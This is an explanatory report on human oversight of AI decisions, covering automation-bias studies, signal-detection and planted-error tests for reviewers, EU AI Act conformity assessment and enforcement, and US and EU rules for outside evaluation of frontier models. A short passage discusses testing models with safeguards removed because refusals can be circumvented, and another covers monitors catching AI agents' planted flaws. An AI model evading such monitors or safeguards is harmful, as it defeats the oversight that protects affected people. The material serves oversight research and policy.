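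Before the experiment, the researchers taught the clinicians how reliable the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. The screen displayed a confidence level with each diagnosis. The AI still misled clinicians at every level of experience, most often when its stated confidence was low. All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. An overseer's claim to be aware of automation bias is therefore poor evidence that they can resist it.

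Radiologists reading mammograms were much worse at resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study published in July 2026 in which suggestions that wrongly gave the all-clear reduced readers' median sensitivity by 32 percentage points. Readers also fixed their gaze less often, which suggests they searched the images less thoroughly.

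These results do not show how often doctors catch errors in general. Dratsch and colleagues first gave doctors a run of correct answers, followed by made-up advice that was wrong 30% of the time, while the knee AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. In each experiment, experience reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

Some designs help reviewers by making a recommendation easier to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the researchers built for a Los Angeles court. The court reviews up to 30,000 debt cases a year in which the creditor has asked to win by default. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking over a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 judgments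 that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

The assistant gives a recommendation on each requirement and links it to the relevant quotation or table in the file, so a reviewer can check a payment date, for example, by looking at the highlighted line. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a long search through the documents. The students had more time than court staff, so the benefit could be larger in a busy court. The trial mainly shows that AI can help a person review a file, not that the person reliably catches the AI's mistakes.

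*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined which cases human reviewers should see. The reviewers checked whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate. A second AI, given the same task, was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the reviewers' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where this AI was least confident, the people did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

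The researchers then tested ten forms of AI assistance. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they benefited when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This result casts doubt on laws and guidelines that recommend explanations as the remedy for automation bias.

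Reviewers may not concentrate on the doubtful cases unless someone organises the work that way. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading all the tests themselves. Some later suggested looking first at critical cases, such as students whom the AI had given too few points to pass. Regrading every test may catch errors, but it removes most of the reason for using the AI.

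### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at spotting them or simply by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, distinguishes between the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

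A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs rejected. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a sensitivity of 0.

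The other quantity is the criterion, which measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an output:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower value means the reviewer rejects more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies these measures to language models that oversee other models. It points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether an overseer has become better at telling correct output from faulty output or merely more inclined to reject.

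Suppose four people each review the same 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | Total rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 45 | 95 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Boris | 80 | 270 | 350 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Clara | 50 | 450 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| David | 80 | 45 | 125 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Clara, who tosses a coin for each output, rejects more outputs than anyone else but catches no more errors than Anna. Boris catches 30 more errors than Anna because he rejects far more outputs, both correct and wrong, but he is slightly worse than she is at telling the two apart. David is the best of the four and rejects only 30 more outputs than Anna.

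An employer might still prefer Boris to Anna. He prevents 30 more errors than she does but wrongly rejects 225 more correct outputs, so he is the better choice if a missed error is more than 7.5 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. That could be the case in cancer screening but not in spam filtering. Article 14 does not specify how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, so a company has to decide for itself. An auditor needs both rates to judge that decision.

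The same calculation gives a rough comparison of real overseers. In the knee experiment, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 67% of the cases the AI got wrong and disagreed with it in fewer than 1% of the cases it got right. This gives a sensitivity of about 2.9 and a criterion of about 1, meaning that they could tell good diagnoses from bad ones very well but needed strong evidence before they disagreed with the AI.

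*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a much weaker result on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. People rejected the AI's suggestion 39% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right, a sensitivity of only about 0.5. After rejecting a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer just 28.9% of the time. When a job requires reviewers to replace bad outputs, a test should therefore count corrections as well as rejections.

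### What an override rate can prove

Companies usually know how often reviewers override a system, but seldom know the hit rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch. If they also know how often the system is wrong, they can use the override rate to calculate the highest possible hit rate. Suppose a system errs in 500 of 10,000 cases and reviewers override 100 outputs. Reviewers caught at most 100 of the 500 errors, or 20%. If only 60 of the overrides were right, they caught 12%.

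A high override rate does not show that reviewers are catching errors. If 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers override 600, they may have caught every error, or they may have caught none and rejected 600 correct outputs. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its outputs. Such guidance encourages people to disagree more often, but the judges in his review did so without improving their decisions.

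The figure of 500 errors also needs a source, and the provider's own accuracy tests may not match the cases that a particular employer or bank receives. A better method is for independent experts to judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the system or the reviewer decided. This would reveal more than the records that the Amsterdam court wanted from Uber, because it would show whether reviewers had decided correctly.

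### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the hit rate directly by planting outputs that it knows to be wrong. A short test can give a fairly strong result. If a reviewer catches exactly 90% of errors, the probability of catching *n* in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, this probability has to be 5% or less:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

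n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

To show at the 5% significance level that they catch at least 90% of errors, a reviewer has to catch 29 planted errors in a row. A reviewer whose true rate is 90% has a 5.2% chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29. Showing a rate of at least 95% takes 59 catches in a row, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

A reviewer who catches 98% of errors has only a 56% chance of passing a test that requires catching all 29 planted errors. A test with 46 planted errors that allows one miss gives the same assurance, and the same reviewer would have a 77% chance of passing it. Since good reviewers can fail either test, a failure is a reason to test more and does not prove that the reviewer is bad.

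At the invented bank described earlier, where reviewers spend four minutes on each file, reviewing 29 files with planted errors would take one person just under two hours. Making the errors realistic is harder. A missing signature is much easier to spot than a plausible income figure copied from someone else's payslip, so a reviewer who catches every missing signature may still miss most of the system's actual mistakes. The best source of planted errors is therefore the system's own past mistakes. The calculation also assumes that each catch is independent of the others, so 29 versions of the same error would reveal little.

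A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only caught errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses how to test people who work with AI, concludes that tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The bank should therefore also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

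A bank that pools the results of ten reviewers measures the team's performance but may overlook a reviewer who catches almost nothing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes pooling on a larger scale for companies whose own AI agents do much of the work, by measuring the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. This is a sensible measure of overall safety, but the share can be low even when the reviewers perform poorly. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 flaws and the reviewers catch only half of the remaining ten, just 5% get through.

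### Checklists, experiments and a combination

In a 2025 paper contrasting checklists with experiments on overseers, Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist can grow without limit. Each item, such as "adequate training", raises further questions about who needs which skills and how long a shift may last. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that recorded procedure is also a poor measure of an overseer's real ability. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which a checklist cannot measure.

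Experiments do measure outcomes, but they have several problems of their own.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to these experiments. Langer and colleagues expect that reliable conclusions will often require several studies. The Joint Research Centre needed more than 1,900 participants, including the applicants, to answer a few questions about one simplified task. A small company could not repeat that, but it could afford a test with 29 or 46 planted errors. Such a test can only establish whether a particular team catches errors. Comparing designs or explaining why people miss errors requires a large experiment.

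Results from one setting may also not apply in another. Doctors read scans with AI advice in both the knee and mammogram experiments, but in one they resisted most of the wrong advice, while in the other many accepted it. A provider that tests its hiring tool with ten rested recruiters learns little about how well one recruiter with 600 applications and two days to review them would catch errors. Langer and colleagues suggest basing requirements on reviews that combine many studies. These could identify features that usually help, such as links to evidence, but an employer would still have to test its own staff under its own workload.

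Some decisions have no agreed right answer. In the debt cases, trained law students following detailed guidelines still disagreed in 12% of cases about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, so Worledge and colleagues had three students check each case and took the majority view. A majority vote works when the law determines the answer and people merely misread the file. It works less well for fairness, because no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once.

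Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to repeat a test. The experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that a test can go out of date even if the system and staff stay the same. As their reviewers improved with practice, showing them evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment only when a checklist leaves doubt. This would save money but would often miss the cases that most need testing. In the knee experiment, clinicians had instruction, examples of the AI's mistakes and a confidence display, and were free to disagree with the AI. A checklist drawn from Article 14 would have left little doubt about their oversight, yet the AI still misled them 132 times.

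A better combination would start with the checklist, which an inspector could use to reject, without an experiment, any arrangement where reviewers cannot see the relevant file or lack the authority to change a decision. Arrangements that pass would then need a planted-error test if they are used for high-stakes decisions. The provider could test its screen with experienced users before selling the system, as Green proposes for government agencies. The deployer could run a shorter test with its own staff and caseload, and repeat it at fixed intervals and after any change to the system, the screen or the workload.

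A regulator or standards body would still have to set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for each kind of use, such as hiring or credit scoring. If companies chose their own thresholds, one could aim to catch 90% of errors and another 50%, and both could report success.

It would also cover unfairness only partly. Researchers could give reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name or gender, with different recommendations from the system, and check whether the reviewers treat both applicants alike. Worledge and colleagues used a similar method on their assistant, changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and found no meaningful difference in its accuracy. With human reviewers, the two files would have to go to different people or appear weeks apart, because anyone who saw both at once would recognise the test. Even then, the result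 would show only whether reviewers were consistent, and they could consistently accept a rule that unfairly disadvantages one group.

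## Who checks compliance with the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, and for most high-risk systems it lets the provider judge whether its own oversight measures are good enough. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and regulated products before sale. National authorities can examine any high-risk system afterwards, but the duties they would enforce do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

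### Three routes through conformity assessment

The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including hiring, credit, education, policing and asylum, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, a procedure the Act calls internal control (Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, an online edition of the provision). A company that sells software for examining asylum claims, for example, assesses its own product.

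The legislators explained in the preamble that professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, so they wanted to limit outside assessment of other AI systems, at least at first. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to these seven areas.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote identification and emotion recognition. A provider of these systems may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body, even if it has applied part of a standard (Article 43, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

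The provider may choose any notified body and pays for its work, so the arrangement scores 2 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale. If the system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. That arrangement is closer to a 3 because the provider cannot choose the assessor.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) and the technical documentation. It can demand the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own, and inspect the trained model if all its other checks are not enough. This is far more access than New York's hiring law gives an auditor.

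The third route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The provider follows the procedure in the product's safety law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Such a system is high-risk only if that law requires a third-party assessment, so an outside body is usually involved.

The July 2026 amendment, reproduced online in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires assessments under this route to cover the provider's quality management system as well. It also narrows the route, because software used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the AI Act.

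### From classification to sale

The hiring tool that the software firm sells to the hotel chain would take the first route. The firm begins by deciding whether the tool is high-risk. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform narrow procedural tasks or prepare for a human assessment. The exemption might apply to a program that converts CVs into a common format, but not to the firm's tool, because it profiles applicants.

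A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to an authority on request, but nobody has to approve the claim. Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who cannot overturn the output does not qualify a system for the exemption.

| Step | What the software firm does | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
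| Classification | Decides whether the tool is high-risk | None |
| Quality management | Sets up procedures for design, data, testing and monitoring | None |
| Technical documentation | Describes the tool, its data, its test results and its oversight measures | None |
| Internal control | Compares its procedures and documentation with the Act | None |
| Declaration | Signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking | None |
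| Registration | Enters the tool in an EU database | The public can read the entry, but nobody has to approve it |

Under internal control, the firm verifies its own quality management system, checks its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It keeps the documentation for ten years. The public database entry identifies the tool and its purpose but does not include the full technical documentation.

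Suppose the firm sets the warning threshold for transcripts at a word error rate of 25%, honestly believing that this is enough. It can record the decision and sign the declaration. No independent person has to review the threshold before the hotel starts using the tool, even if the 60 applicants with error rates between 15% and 25% are mostly non-native speakers whose scores are too low.

Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and a signed declaration makes clear who is responsible. Self-assessment works best for faults that become obvious in use, such as a leaking kettle. If a hiring tool wrongly ranks an applicant 412th, the applicant sees only a rejection and the hotel sees 30 acceptable candidates, so neither is likely to notice the error. The case for an outside check is therefore stronger for a hiring tool than for many products that already need one.

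### What a harmonised standard would settle

Harmonised standards are supposed to give providers that assess themselves more specific criteria than the word "effectively". Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

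CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission describes the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote and do not write the text.

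The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to specify which human-oversight measures a provider builds into a system and which it leaves to the deployer, with more specific measures for particular kinds of system where justified. Human oversight is the subject of the draft standard prEN 18229-1, which could set out, for instance, how a hiring tool must warn a recruiter about an unreliable transcript and how the firm should test the warning.

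The Commission will assess each finished standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. If the committee takes these criteria seriously, a requirement such as "the interface supports the operator's awareness" will be too vague, and the standard will need something like a test with planted errors.

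Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This suits a product like a pressure valve, but it hinders good oversight because the standard cannot limit how many files the hotel's recruiters handle each day.

The standard might solve this by requiring the software firm to test its screen at a stated pace, say 30 recordings a day, and to give that pace as the limit in the instructions for use. Article 26 already requires the hotel to follow those instructions, so the hotel would have to keep to the limit.

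The committee is very late with the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The first finished standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development at that point.

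The Commission could write common specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman it was not planning to. It preferred to fill the gap with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance may help a provider understand its duties, but it creates no presumption of compliance.

### The dispute over closed committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that outsiders could not see who was writing the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids them to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Working documents are supposed to stay inside the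 participating organisations.

The CJEU ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In its reply, the Commission argued that this ruling does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it did not hold the minutes or know the experts' affiliations. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

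The distinction is reasonable, but it does not answer the main complaint. By the time a standard becomes part of the law, the committee has already chosen its thresholds, and the minutes may be the only record of who argued for them. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the CJEU had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

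The complainant also says that large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission disputes this, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, and notes that a small-business association leads the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. The survey does not refute the complaint, since an independent consultant may work for a technology company. The Commission also considers a central role for industry reasonable, because the work is highly technical and companies will be the main users of the standards. That is a fair reason to include industry's engineers, but it does not explain why their employers should be kept secret.

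European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more transparent. Her suggestions are not binding, so the Commission can keep its present practice.

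### Why a management certificate is not enough

While companies wait for the European standards, they can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates, adding AI-specific rules, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the standard's impartiality requirements among the existing rules on auditors' independence.

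The certificate is more trustworthy evidence about the organisation if the certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006, because the certifier should then have auditors who understand AI and no stake in the client's success beyond the fee. But the certifier examines whether the company has a working system for setting AI policies, assessing risks and correcting problems. It does not have to determine whether a particular hiring tool gives recruiters the five abilities in Article 14.

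An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a company's management meets the AI Act. The Commission compared the standard with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management, and judged it unsuitable because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and concept of risk. Roughly, the standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to the people affected.

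The software firm could therefore hold a valid certificate from an impartial certifier and still sell a tool that breaks the law. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue more generally that independence cannot make up for an audit that examines the wrong things, and that a high grade then provides "only well-attested irrelevance". The certificate still has some use, because a firm with orderly records will find internal control easier, but a hotel would be wrong to accept it as proof of compliance.

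### What authorities can do after the sale

The market surveillance authority is the first outsider with the power to examine the hiring tool in depth. The provider must give it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. The authority can carry out inspections and tests. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found the documents, data and tests insufficient.

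This order suits the transcript problem. An inspector could probably discover that the tool gives non-native speakers lower scores by using the test data and a few hundred sample recordings, without needing the code.

If the authority finds that a risky system does not comply, it can order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the provider fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system itself. It can also review a provider's claim that a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

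Breaches of the main high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A software firm with 80 employees and a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum fine of €600,000. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Deployers and notified bodies that neglect their duties can also be fined.

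These powers are much stronger than those behind New York's hiring law, and the authority would score 3 for independence. Its weak point is how cases reach it. Providers must report serious incidents, and anyone can complain, but a rejected applicant rarely has evidence that a transcript was wrong. The authority must take complaints into account, but complainants have no right to a decision under the Act. New York's agency received two complaints in two years, which suggests that European authorities will need to choose systems to inspect themselves. They can choose from the tools registered in the public database, a list that New York lacks.

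### One system in several countries

Each member state chooses its own authorities. Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, which has published a detailed guideline on human oversight. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency a market surveillance authority and made AgID, the agency for digital administration, responsible for designating notified bodies. Finland divided supervision among existing regulators under a law in force since January 2026.

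Each type of authority has drawbacks. A new agency like AESIA can concentrate AI expertise but has to recruit it. A cybersecurity agency has technical staff, but they may know little about discrimination in hiring. Sectoral regulators know their industries, but each may have only a few people who can test an AI model. It is also hard to tell from an authority's formal designation how many systems it can examine in a year.

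Governments were supposed to have their authorities in place by August 2025. Almost a year later, the European Union gave "delayed establishment of the governance and the conformity assessment frameworks at national level" as one reason for amending the Act. The amendment is meant to make notified bodies available sooner. A body that already certifies products such as medical devices can reuse its existing documents and, where the relevant product law provides for it, submit a single application under both that law and the AI Act.

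The same hiring tool could therefore be treated differently across the EU. One authority might accept a warning threshold of 25%, while another demands 15%. One might inspect hiring tools every year and another only after a complaint. Governments also set their own rules on penalties within the Act's limits and decide how far their public bodies can be fined, so a city that misuses a benefits system might be fined in one country but not in another.

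Several mechanisms limit these differences. If an authority restricts a system, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, and if none of them does, the other authorities must take appropriate action too. If one does, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Harmonised standards and Commission guidelines should reduce disagreements in advance, and the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the law means.

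This procedure handles an authority that does too much far better than one that does nothing. A ban in Spain requires a response from Italy and Finland, but if none of the three authorities investigates, there is no measure to object to. Differences in staff and priorities may therefore matter more than differences in legal interpretation.

Central enforcement could reduce the problem for some systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that the amendment expands the office's enforcement role. National authorities would normally still supervise a specialised hiring tool from a small software firm.

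### The case for and against the delay

Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

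The main argument for delay is that the standards are missing. Without them, each provider would have had to decide for itself what "effectively" means, and might then have had to redesign its product when the standard appeared. The EU's legislators concluded that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

The problem was worse for biometric systems. Where no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, Article 43 requires every provider to use a notified body instead of internal control. The national arrangements for designating notified bodies were late as well, so a provider could have met every technical requirement and still had nobody to assess its system.

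This argument is weaker for the hiring tool. Its maker may use internal control whether or not a standard exists, and the text of Article 14 has been public since 2024. The firm could have tested whether recruiters notice bad transcripts without waiting for a standard. A shorter delay for such systems, or one limited to fines, would have dealt with much of the uncertainty while letting the duties begin.

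The extra 16 months give companies time to prepare, but also let them put more systems on the market that will be exempt from the new duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment clarifies that a system qualifies if at least one unit was on the market before the deadline. If the software firm sells its tool to one hotel in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version to others in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

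In the meantime, discrimination law and Article 22 of the GDPR still protect job applicants, and authorities can already enforce the AI Act's bans. But applicants have to wait longer for the duties that would make logs, technical documentation and other evidence of a faulty tool available.

Some critics object for the opposite reason, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026) argues this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, and adds that the amendment is largely cosmetic and only bought time. Critics who want stricter protection can agree with the second point, because the amendment left the duty of effective oversight as vague as before.

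Whether the extra time helps depends on how soon JTC 21 finishes its standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union confederation's bulletin on the committee's work, explains that the Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies can plan around them and a slow committee can no longer delay the rules. But if the oversight standard is still unfinished in December 2027, providers of hiring tools will have to sign their declarations without it, and authorities will have to judge those declarations against the text of Article 14 alone.

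## Outside evaluation of the most capable AI models

In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test a model for dangers, such as whether it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The possible dangers are harder to list for a general-purpose model, which can help with almost anything, than for a hiring tool, which has one job. The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation of the companies that have signed it. California and New York only require large developers to report how far outsiders were involved, so a developer may lawfully report that none were.

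### The EU code of practice

Under the AI Act, developers must evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't require outside testers, but signatories to the voluntary code commit, under its safety and security chapter, to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff.

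A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full risk assessment, or if an early search for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, fails. If it finds none, the signatory must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

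The company itself decides whether these exceptions apply, but has to justify its decision to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. If outside evaluators did take part, the company attaches their reports where available and explains why it chose those evaluators. The public may see only a summary.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has not signed the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, experts the AI Office appoints would score 3, while an evaluator the developer hires scores 2.

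### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that New York copied from California in its latest amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

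The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions outside evaluators twice. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When it releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". SB 53 contains the same two provisions. The word "how" could suggest that a developer must use outsiders at least sometimes, but neither law sets a minimum amount of testing.

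A developer must follow its own framework, which can make outside testing compulsory but also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing for every new model, and a rival promises outside testing "where useful". If both allow one week, only the first has broken the law. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first company can avoid a violation by weakening its promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

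| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Yes, for signatories | No | No |
| When may a developer skip it? | The model is no riskier than an assessed one, or no qualified evaluator is available | Whenever its own framework allows | Whenever its own framework allows |
| What must it disclose? | Outside reports, or reasons for having none, to the AI Office | The extent of outside involvement, to the public | The extent of outside involvement, to the public |
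| Who enforces the rule? | The AI Office | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |

New York initially passed an audit requirement. Legislators removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The state opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The same day, Shanklin reported in *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) that a state research centre would check companies' work. These checks could partly replace the audit requirement, but the RAISE Act gives the state no right to access unreleased models, so the centre may have to rely on developers' cooperation.

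Illinois passed the first law in an American state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

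The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the law's section on frameworks, not whether its model is dangerous. A company whose framework commits it to little could therefore get a clean report. Audits under the Digital Services Act have a similar weakness when auditors adopt a platform's own definitions.

### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators with the most basic access use the model as customers do, typing in requests and reading the answers. Deeper access may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and the ability to train it further. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research finding that access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

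Evaluators also need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about making a dangerous virus, and it refuses 196 of them. This shows that the safeguards usually work against direct questions, but not what the model knows. If the version without safeguards answers 150 of the 200 correctly, the danger is much greater than it appeared from the refusals, because someone may find a way around the safeguards or steal the model. The evaluator has to test both versions to measure the model's ability as well as the protection against its misuse.

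Evaluators need time because a person has to interpret the results. If an evaluator runs 50 long tasks ten times each, reading the 500 records at 30 minutes each takes 250 hours. Five people working eight-hour days could read fewer than half of them in three days. They could have an AI read the rest, but would then need to check whether it had missed the same problems as the model under test.

Auditors need internal documents to learn who can copy a model, whether staff ignored a warning, or how the company uses the model internally, because testing does not reveal these things. The main bill before Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would therefore give auditors access to records, staff and systems. A developer could still restrict their notes and require them to work on its premises.

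The evaluator's right to publish affects how much the public can learn from an outside evaluation. Under the RAISE Act, a developer can summarise outside evaluators' involvement in its own words. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators of the largest companies would send their report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government saw it. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

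### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

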